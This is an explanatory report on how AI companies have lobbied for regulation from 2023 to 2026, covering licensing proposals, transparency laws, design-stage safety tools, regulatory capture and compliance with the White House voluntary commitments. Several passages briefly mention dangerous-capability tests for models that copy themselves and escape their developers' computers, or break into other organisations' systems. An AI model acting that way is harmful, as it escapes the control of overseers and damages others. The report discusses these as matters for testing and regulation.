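# AI developers' proposals for faster regulation and their methods for building responsibility into AI design

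## What AI developers ask of governments and what they promise of their own design work

Since 2023, companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have asked governments to regulate them, and increasingly to do it faster. Most of the requests come from developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These companies include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Their proposals range from requiring companies to publish test results to requiring them to get a licence before releasing a model. The same companies say they address risks while planning and building a system, not only after releasing it. This approach is usually called "responsible by design" and consists of assessments, internal reviews and written safety rules.

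The companies themselves say their design work does not make regulation unnecessary. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, lists the company's internal safeguards and then adds that technical work inside individual laboratories "will not be enough". By late 2026 such statements were common. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on November 30 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI published, within hours of each other, calls for limits on AI development.

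### Why developers say the law is too slow

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for faster regulation in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) because AI advances more quickly than Congress legislates. He wrote that AI models could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier, and that they now wrote most of the software at the leading AI developers. Congress can take several years to act on anything, and Amodei argued that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", his term for AI that outperforms experts in most fields and runs in a great many copies.

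The dates mostly support the comparison. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in early April 2026, and by June it had released Fable 5 as well. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the final text appeared in July 2024, the EU amended it in May 2026, and the last rules will apply in August 2028. Delays continued after the law passed. In May 2023 the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for technical standards that makers of high-risk systems could follow to show compliance. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard came out in October 2026. In Washington, eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills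 Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

Governments that act quickly must still decide what kind of rule to write. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma: people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He says Anthropic therefore asked only for transparency at first, because rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Mythos changed this reasoning by showing that frontier models pose serious cybersecurity risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls the same problem an "evidence dilemma" and favours laws that generate evidence to inform later ones. It takes this approach from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state used as a basis for legislation.

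John Bailey draws a more cautious lesson from the same speed of change. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, he treats mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The missed European deadlines are decent evidence for his point about detailed technical rules, but they are less relevant to a duty to test models that leaves the choice of tests to specialists.

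There are also reasons to doubt that slow government is the only cause of delayed regulation. The executive branch can act quickly. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* describes restrictions that the US government placed on both models in June 2026, about two months after the Mythos announcement and over Anthropic's objection. The companies also contributed to some of the delay. Lehane acknowledges that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the California bills it now supports.

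Critics most often question the developers' motives. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's latest plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation shaped to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models cannot. Lehane replies that the rules should bind only a handful of well-resourced laboratories. Whether that answers the objection depends on which companies a law covers and what it requires of them.

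### Regulatory tools, from the weakest to the strongest

A duty to publish information leaves every decision with the developer. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, works largely this way. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* explains that developers must post a transparency report before release, and that large developers must also include their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Much of this material often appears in a system card, a document released with a model that describes its tests, limits and safeguards. Outsiders can criticise the evidence the company provides, but they cannot delay the release.

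Developers file incident reports after something has gone wrong. The law defines a serious incident, the developer judges whether an event fits the definition, and a public body receives the report. In California that body is the Office of Emergency Services, which will release anonymised summaries from 2027. The reports are valuable because they describe real failures instead of predicted ones, but they come too late to help the first victims. OpenAI wants the duty to report to apply before release as well. If a model under test broke into another organisation's protected systems, the developer would have to notify that organisation promptly.

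Required pre-deployment testing produces evidence about a model's dangers before the public can use it. The developer, a government body or an independent evaluator (an outside body that tests models or audits safety practices) tests for the dangers named in a law. The US government's testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. A law can require tests without giving anyone the power to act on the results. Under OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law, the evaluator cannot block a release, so a developer could release a model despite a bad result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* contrasts this limit with Anthropic's plan.

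An outside audit examines the company as well as the model. Auditors inspect records and safeguards, usually at fixed intervals, and judge whether the developer met its obligations. In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring such audits, as PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) reports. An audit's value depends largely on the auditor's access and on who chooses the auditor. Some proposals go further and call for embedded evaluators, who would work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee and could observe a model's development instead of reading about it afterwards.

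A power to block would let the government decide whether an AI model is released. Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. Qualified third parties would test a model for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could stop or reverse its release if the results showed unacceptable danger. Amodei would limit the power to those four risks and wants protection against political favouritism. In June 2026, Axios judged Anthropic's ideas to be far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by December three federal bills contained some power to block dangerous models.

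Under a licensing system, a developer needs the government's permission before it trains or releases a model, and it must supply the evidence to justify that permission. If an agency has not finished its review by the planned launch date, the model has to wait, whereas under a power to block it goes out unless officials intervene in time. This difference matters a great deal if governments are as slow as the companies say, because a slow regulator may fail to block any models in time but may hold up all of them if each needs a licence.

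### Tools that developers use while they design a system

An impact assessment is a structured review, during design, of whom a system may affect and how the team will reduce harm. For software that sorts job applications, which the EU counts as a high-risk use, the product team would write down who applies for the jobs, what happens to a good candidate whom the software ranks low, and whether a person checks the ranking. The team usually answers these questions itself, using plans, user research and early tests. The design is still easy to change at that stage, but there is little evidence about how the finished product will behave.

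A review board includes people from outside the product team, typically staff from legal, security, policy and research. They read the assessment and test results, and can approve the project, demand changes or refuse it. They may meet at the planning stage and again before release. They still work for the company, so the board's power depends on whether executives who want to launch can overrule it.

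A safety framework is a published set of rules that covers a developer's whole series of models. It sets out which risks the company tests for and what the company does when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. It also includes procedures for deciding whether a risk is acceptable and for assigning responsibility inside the company. Such rules can apply well before a model's public release. Lehane says OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend, before it allowed broader internal use of its Astra model.

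A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a developer might argue that a model cannot give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. The case would break this into smaller claims, such as that the model fails the relevant tests, that the testers tried hard enough to draw out its abilities, and that filters stop any remaining harmful requests. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a reader can challenge any of them. Company executives normally decide whether the case is good enough, though a regulator could demand to see it and decide for itself.

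| Stage | The developer's own tools | Tools of government |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Impact assessment; early review board meeting | Licence to train, where a law covers training |
| Training | Tests under the safety framework | Embedded evaluators; orders to halt training |
| Release, including wide internal use | Review board approval; framework decision; safety case | Transparency report; required testing; power to block; licence to release |
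| Use | Monitoring; incident response; revised assessments | Incident reports; regular audits; orders to withdraw a model |

What developers ask of governments overlaps with what they promise to do themselves. California now requires large developers to have a framework, which used to be a voluntary promise, though each company still writes most of its own. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) notes that the framework must cover reviews before external release or extensive internal use. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an emerging consensus around rules of this type.

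There is plenty of evidence on the design tools, but most of it comes from interviews. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on responsible AI. They found that companies increasingly adopt toolkits, guidelines and documentation, while staff often lack training and organisational support. Of the studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, which gives them a close view of the practice and also some stake in it. Interviews can show whether staff use a tool and what gets in their way, but they are much weaker evidence that the resulting product harms fewer people.

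### Compute thresholds and preemption

Laws on frontier models usually define which models they cover by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the initial training. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, most of the law's duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

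A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over California's threshold. If the developer finds a way to reach the same ability with half the data, the total falls to 6 × 10^25 and the law no longer covers the model.

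Compute is useful for regulation because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until the model exists. Amodei's proposal keeps a compute threshold to select the models that must undergo testing. OpenAI asks for "capability-based" regulation, which is more closely tied to the danger but requires someone to run reliable tests first, even on models that may turn out to fall outside the law.

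US companies also care about which government makes the rules. Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law, so Congress can override state rules on a subject. This is called preemption. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft bill that would have preempted state AI laws. A weak federal law with preemption could leave developers with fewer duties than they would have with no federal law. The three main bills of December 2026 would leave stronger state laws in place.

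### The law in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute on frontier models, but an executive order directs agencies to set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before broader release. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the AI Law Tracker. All three let developers meet certain state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. The EU's AI Act covers much more than frontier models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, it sorts AI systems into four risk levels and bans nine practices. The ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual sexual imagery or child sexual abuse material, took effect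 this month. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Most rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, will apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2, 2028.

A proposed law can sound strict but leave the final decision to the developer, and a company can complete thousands of assessments without changing a product. Two questions therefore apply to every measure, whether it comes from a government or the company itself: what would it require anyone to do, and what evidence shows that it works?

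## The 2023 proposals to license powerful AI models

Licensing is the strictest of these tools, and AI companies asked for it early. On May 16, 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged a US Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI models. Nine days later, Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, published a more detailed licensing plan. In July, staff from several AI companies wrote a paper with academics and policy researchers on how such a system could work. Congress never passed a licensing law, and the companies moved on to other proposals.

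### Altman's request to the Senate

Senator John Kennedy asked the three witnesses which two or three rules they would write. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman first proposed an agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He then asked for safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. A model would have to pass these tests before release. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit the results.

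Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on which models should require a licence. Altman said a threshold based on training compute would be easiest, though the agency would have to change it as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, and gave two impromptu examples: a model that can manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs, and one that could help create new biological agents. He wanted to exempt small companies, independent researchers and open-source developers from licensing.

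Altman was less clear about whether any existing product would need a licence. He agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham that the tools OpenAI was creating should be licensed. He later told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was meant for future models, as companies approached artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). He also told her that existing models did not require a new agency, which implies that OpenAI would not have needed a licence for its products in 2023.

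Altman's written request was also softer. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) asked the government to "consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. Registration only requires a developer to tell the government that a model exists, so legislators could have followed this proposal without requiring anyone to get permission.

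At least four senators at the hearing supported a new federal agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. One of them, Graham, compared AI models to nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a licence. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI companies, wanted a review before wide release, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review of medicines. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, disagreed and asked for what she called "precision regulation", as Associated Press' *ChatGPT chief says artificial intelligence should be regulated* (2023) reported. She meant rules for particular uses of AI, such as in elections, enforced by existing agencies.

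### Microsoft's five points

Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), a blueprint with a foreword by the company's president, Brad Smith, endorsed Altman's call and supported a new regulator. Part of it describes Microsoft's internal rules for responsible design, which a later section covers. The policy part has five points:

1. **Government safety frameworks.** The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published a voluntary guide to managing AI risks four months earlier. Microsoft wanted an executive order requiring companies that sell critical AI systems to the government to attest that they follow it.
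2. **Safety brakes.** AI that controls power grids, water systems or city traffic would need a built-in means of detecting unintended behaviour and switching the system off. The government would decide which systems need a brake, and operators would test the brakes regularly.
3. **A legal framework that follows the technology.** Applications, models and data centres would each have their own duties. The licensing scheme belongs here.
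4. **Transparency and access.** Microsoft promised an annual report on its own practices. It also supported a public register of high-risk AI systems, labels on AI-generated content in important settings, and more computing power for academic researchers.
5. **Public-private partnerships.** Companies and governments would use AI together on social problems.

Only the second and third points would give a public body much power over a developer that disagreed with it. The first relies on companies vouching for themselves, and the fifth is an offer of cooperation.

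### How Microsoft's licences would work

The government would first decide which models count as "highly capable" and therefore need a licence, with technical advice from Microsoft and other leading developers. Microsoft accepted a compute threshold as a start, but called it imperfect and unlikely to last, and wanted to replace it soon with a capability threshold.

A developer would then notify the regulator before starting a large training run. The developer would assess the model for dangerous or unexpected abilities, and experts from inside and outside the company would test it extensively at several checkpoints before release. The terms of release would depend on the remaining risk and on how well users and regulators could manage it. Monitoring would continue for as long as the model was in use.

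Microsoft thought the regulator could enforce all this only by licensing data centres too. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in one place, which are hard to hide, whereas a finished model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) are easy to copy and send abroad. To get a licence, a data centre's operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design, and possibly for compliance with export controls. The operator might also have to report any customer whose use of computing power looked like a large training run, which would help the regulator find developers who had not applied for a licence.

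Banks must verify who their customers are and watch for suspicious transactions, a duty known as "know your customer". Microsoft proposed extending this to three duties for AI, which it called KY3C. A developer would have to know its cloud, by using only licensed data centres. For sensitive uses, the company that deals directly with a customer would have to know that customer. The third duty, to know one's content, would give the public a right to know, through labels, when AI had made or altered a video or a recording.

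| Layer | Examples from 2023 | Proposed duties |
|---|---|---|
| Application | ChatGPT; a bank's lending software | Obey existing law, such as the ban on discrimination in lending |
| Model | GPT-4 | Meet safety and security requirements before release; hold a licence |
| Infrastructure | Microsoft's data centre in Iowa | Hold a licence; secure the site; check customers for sensitive uses |

If a bank used GPT-4 to help decide on mortgages, the bank would answer for any discrimination under existing laws. OpenAI would be responsible for testing the model, and Microsoft for securing the computers it ran on. This division is sensible because each company answers for what it can control. OpenAI can test a model for its ability to help with biological weapons, which a bank cannot do, but it cannot foresee every loan decision. The division is harder to apply when a fault in the model causes an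 application to do harm, and Microsoft acknowledged that companies would often share responsibility.

Microsoft also had a commercial interest in the bottom layer. It sold cloud computing and had built OpenAI a supercomputer with more than 10,000 advanced chips in its Iowa data centre. Requiring all developers of powerful models to use licensed data centres would favour companies that already ran secure ones. Microsoft replied that developers would have several suppliers to choose from and could get their own facilities licensed. The strength of that reply depends on the cost of meeting the standard, which Microsoft did not estimate. It also proposed no compute figure for the threshold and no deadline for the regulator's decisions, so it was unclear how many models the scheme would cover or how long decisions would take.

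### The paper *Frontier AI Regulation* and the case for licensing

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) made the most careful argument for licensing. Eight of its 24 authors listed an affiliation with an AI company or its research arm: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere. The others came mostly from universities and research institutes. According to a note on the first page, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by an author's employer. The paper therefore shows what some company staff thought worth proposing, but it did not commit the companies to anything.

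The argument starts from three problems. First, a model can develop dangerous abilities that nobody predicted. Second, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model that is widely used. Third, models spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. These problems make it risky to wait for harm and then punish the developer, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

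Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks for regulation:

- **Standards.** Experts from companies, universities and civil society would write safety standards and keep revising them. The authors suggested starting with risk assessments, outside scrutiny, release decisions tied to the assessed risk, and monitoring after release.
- **Visibility.** Developers would register and report to regulators, and the law would protect employees who disclose dangers.
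- **Compliance.** The options run from voluntary certification, through an authority that can fine developers, to licences.

Licensing is one option within the third block. "Frontier AI Regulation" distinguishes a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one. A deployment licence resembles drug approval, where a company must show test results before it can sell a drug. The paper suggests this might not be enough for AI, because thieves can steal a model before release and a company may use a powerful model internally for months without releasing it. A development licence could require strong security and a risk assessment before training begins. This also has precedents in the United States, where experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

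Supporters could also point to public opinion. The paper cites a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent of Americans supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, and a later survey that put support at 70 percent. These polls measure sympathy for the general idea, but they are weak evidence of support for any particular scheme because respondents did not have to weigh its drawbacks.

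"Frontier AI Regulation" described licensing as justified only for the riskiest activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and weaker tools looked inadequate. It did not treat the models of 2023 as having reached that point, and warned that licensing them could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. It recommended that governments build standards, tests and expertise first.

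### Objections to licensing, and the replies

Critics feared that licences would protect the companies that asked for them. If an application cost $20 million in tests, lawyers and paperwork, it would add 2 percent to the cost of a model that a large developer trains for $1 billion, but 50 percent to the cost of a rival model that a start-up trains for $40 million. Marcus, who supported licensing, warned the senators about this risk.

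Altman's answer, like Lehane's in 2026, was to set the threshold so that the rules covered only the few leading companies. Anderljung and colleagues added that governments could subsidise new entrants' compliance costs. The threshold protects small companies only while dangerous models remain expensive to build. If a $40 million model could do real damage, the agency would have to choose between exempting a dangerous product and burdening a small company. Anderljung and colleagues listed this among their uncertainties, and wrote that if millions of people could afford to build such models, governments might do better to regulate how people use them.

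Licensing is harder to reconcile with open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Altman and Microsoft both said they wanted to protect open models, but Microsoft's scheme would allow highly capable models to run only in licensed data centres, under continuing supervision. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to be able to withdraw a model at short notice, for example by holding back its weights until open release appeared safe enough. Once developers have published a model's weights, they can neither control where it runs nor withdraw it. In practice, an open developer could comply only by staying below the threshold. Some supporters wanted that result. Anderljung and colleagues quote Jason Matheny, chief executive of the research organisation RAND, who argued that the government should be able to stop developers from freely sharing tools above a certain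 size and capability. This would hurt researchers and small companies that rely on free access to strong models, and none of the three proposals estimated by how much.

There was no agreed test for which models needed a licence. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition was "lacking in sufficient precision to be used for regulatory purposes". Requiring a licence for development makes the decision harder, because the agency must make it before there is a model to test. Microsoft proposed starting with a test based on compute and switching to one based on capabilities later, which solves the timing problem but leaves the capability test undefined.

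The agency would also need a standard for deciding which models are safe enough to release. In the paper's examples, the extremes are easy to judge. A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions could be released without restrictions, while an assistant that could design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and order its manufacture, should not be released. Between them is an assistant that helps scientists develop vaccines but, without strong safeguards, can also predict which pathogens would escape a vaccine's protection. The paper proposes allowing safe uses of such a model under tight controls. An agency would probably spend most of its time on cases like this, where it would need judgement and good evidence about the safeguards more than a numerical threshold. Scholars soon examined whether licensing was feasible at all. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) lists several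 such studies, including *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* by Guha and others.

The agency might also struggle to find qualified staff. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing and wanted regulation, told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around 'em". In a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, von Knebel explains why money alone may not solve this. Private companies pay specialists more than regulators can, and some of the necessary knowledge exists only near the frontier of AI development. Governments can borrow staff from companies, but that creates conflicts of interest.

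Anderljung and colleagues proposed the usual safeguards: hire and train experts, consult independent ones, rotate staff between roles, and make departing officials wait before they work for a company they regulated. Microsoft added that agencies could use AI themselves to analyse evidence faster. These steps are reasonable but take years. They support the paper's advice to build expertise before introducing licences, but they would help less if, as Altman said he believed, the dangerous systems might not be very far away.

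Senator Josh Hawley said federal agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they oversee, so he proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the companies instead. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more. Lawsuits don't require a capable agency, but they offer little protection against the sudden, large-scale harms that prompted the licensing proposals.

### Regulatory capture, from Stigler to AI

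Hawley's complaint has a long history in economics. The modern theory of regulatory capture dates from a 1971 paper by the economist George Stigler. In the classic case, established companies support strict rules, such as licensing requirements, because the rules keep competitors out and prices up. A few companies gain a lot from such a rule and will work hard for it, while each customer usually loses too little to fight it.

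Later scholars broadened the theory. Companies can also capture a regulator to weaken its rules or keep them from being enforced, and they can influence legislatures and courts as well as agencies. They may do this without bribes or threats. An official who gets most of their information from the industry, or who admires the people who run it, may come to share its assumptions. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a very wide definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process through which special interests affect state intervention.

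That definition is too broad to be of much use here, since it would count good advice from a company as capture. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it. By this standard, the 2023 licensing proposals were not capture because no policy resulted, though they might have been an attempt at it.

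*Law Proofing the Future* argues that companies can be expected to try to shape AI regulation in their favour because innovation is rapid, regulators know less than the companies, and resources are concentrated in a few firms. Lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn for help to experts who have a stake in the result. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also opposes a central AI regulator, but doubts that technology companies are the main danger. It argues that these companies have seldom lobbied for rules that shut out competitors, and that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies whose income AI threatens would have their own reasons to sway the regulator.

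Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with people who follow AI policy closely, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, in January and February 2024. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, and five were with academics or researchers. The other ten were with people from advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation in the United States, the European Union and Britain. None of the interviewees worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers asked what the public interest required, which companies were trying to influence policy, and how. They also showed each interviewee a table of possible methods. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

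The results do not fit the classic theory well. Most interviewees worried that companies would secure weak rules or none. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that companies were building barriers to entry. One thought a regulatory barrier hardly mattered when a training run already cost a billion dollars. The other said AI developers had little to protect because they had not yet turned their products into a successful business. That reason has weakened now that the leading developers sell AI on a large scale. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured US policy, though many were uneasy about the companies' influence.

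Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials consider, came up as a method of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews. Lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academia in 10, and control of information in 9. Interviewees described companies that warned of losing a race with China, withheld details of their models, or published voluntary safety practices that lawmakers might adopt as the standard. Wei and colleagues also cite reports that many companies which supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private.

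This is useful evidence about what informed outsiders believed, but it cannot show that lobbying changed a particular rule. The sample was small and not random, and the table of methods may have prompted some of the answers. The study also came out of RAND, whose chief executive had called for licensing. Still, a later and quite different study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, points the same way. It identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms, and the claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the justifications it found most often. A company that wanted strict licences to keep out rivals would have little reason to make that claim.

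### What became of the licensing proposals

The push for licensing peaked in Congress in September 2023. Blumenthal and Hawley, despite Hawley's doubts about agencies, published a legislative framework that included licensing by an independent oversight body. In *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, his September 12 testimony to their subcommittee, Smith (2023) said that Microsoft supported this approach. He repeated the proposals for safety brakes and KY3C, and conceded that many important details remained unresolved.

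Congress did not pass the framework into law. The companies had made voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, and in later years they argued mostly over transparency, testing and audits. By 2026 Altman opposed requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a model. This may be partly because in 2023 he had described licences as a rule for systems that did not yet exist, whereas three years later a slow regulator could have delayed OpenAI's next product.

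Some commentators nevertheless described the US government's handling of new models in 2026 as licensing in practice. It lacked a statute, published safety standards, and an agency with the staff to apply them, all of which were essential to the 2023 proposals.

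## The White House voluntary commitments and how far companies kept them

In the summer of 2023, while Congress debated licences for AI, the White House asked AI companies to make voluntary commitments. On July 21, President Biden announced that seven companies had agreed to test their models before release, report on them publicly and take several other precautions. Companies faced no penalty for breaking the commitments, so how far they kept them is a good indication of how much testing and reporting companies will do when no law requires it.

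### The eight commitments

According to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived copy of the White House fact sheet, the companies promised to:

1. test AI systems before release, partly with independent experts;
2. share information about risks with other companies, governments, academics and civil society;
3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and from their own staff;
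4. help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities;
5. develop tools, such as watermarks, that tell users when AI made a piece of content;
6. publish their systems' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses;
7. research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as cancer and climate change.

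The first seven companies to sign were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second round of commitments on September 12, from Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024.

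The commitments did not specify how much testing was enough, when companies had to finish anything, or who would check. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then available, so read literally it exempted GPT-4. The September version instead compared new models with each company's own best model. Companies also promised to work on "protecting children" without specifying from what. All the signers accepted essentially the same text, even though Palantir, for example, did not develop frontier models and had few weights to protect.

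### How the 2025 study scored companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the original text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed it had done what the phrase required, and 0 otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. They searched company documents by hand, used an AI search tool to find more, and stopped at the end of 2024. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as o1 for OpenAI.

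Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies on 30 indicators. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 percent, and the whole team then settled the rest. That agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds, because about half the final scores were 1s and two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

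The third commitment, on model weights, is a good example of how a score arises. It has three indicators:

- The company has security controls specifically for its model weights. General cloud security does not count.
- The company has a programme to detect insider threats to its models or AI services.
- Only staff who need the weights for their jobs can reach them. Limits on access to code or data do not count.

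Anthropic described several controls meant to protect its weights, including a rule that sensitive actions need two people, so it scored 1 on the first indicator. It earned a second point for mentioning an insider risk programme in its safety framework. In the same framework, it discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically say that they restricted access to the weights, so it scored 0 on the third indicator, for a total of two out of three, or 66.7 percent. Anthropic probably did restrict access, since such controls would make little sense otherwise, but the researchers could only score what it had written down.

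Cohere lost the same point for a similar reason. It said that only authorised employees could reach its "cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools", which may well have included the weights. IBM sold security services to customers but did not clearly say that it used them for its own models, and scored 0 on all three indicators.

### What the companies disclosed

The companies scored 53.3 percent on average. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3 percent), followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3). Amazon and Meta both scored 66.7 percent, and nine other companies scored between 36.7 and 53.3 percent. Apple came last with 13.3 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

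| Commitment | Average score | Companies with full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 35% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Information sharing | 53% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Model-weight security | 23% | Palantir, by default |
| Outside reporting of vulnerabilities | 34% | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Labelling AI content | 92% | 14 companies, many by default |
| Public reporting | 64% | Anthropic |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Google |
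| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | None |

Companies scored lowest on the commitment to secure model weights. Palantir received full marks because the commitment hardly applied to it, and ten of the other 15 companies scored zero. The study's abstract gives an average of 17 percent, which matches the scores if Palantir's is counted as zero.

The scores for testing are more worrying, because testing before release was the companies' first commitment. Seven companies showed that their own staff had tested models for misuse, risks to society and threats to national security. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their testing covered every danger named in the commitments, including whether a model can copy itself.

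Companies appear to have done better on public reporting overall, but their results varied by indicator. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps them market the models. Only five published safety evaluations for severe risks, and only five published the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Only Anthropic and OpenAI published both. Amazon, Google and Meta described their adversarial tests but left out the results.

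The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4 percent against 40.7 percent for the other ten companies. Some of this gap, at most 7 of the 34 percentage points, comes from the scoring, since membership was enough to earn two of the 30 points, for sharing information with other companies and for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. The members were also mostly large companies with frontier models and established safety teams, so the gap is weak evidence that the forum improved any company's behaviour.

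### What public disclosure can and cannot show

A score of zero can mean that a company did nothing, that it did something but didn't disclose it, or that it described its work too vaguely. Apple, for instance, said it had tested its models both by hand and automatically, but scored 0 for internal testing because it did not say which risks the tests covered. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything. Companies also have more reason to keep some work secret, since a detailed account of how they protect their model weights could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that for each of the three security indicators, at least one company had publicly disclosed enough to meet it. A company can, for example, say that it has an insider threat programme without giving details that would help someone evade it.

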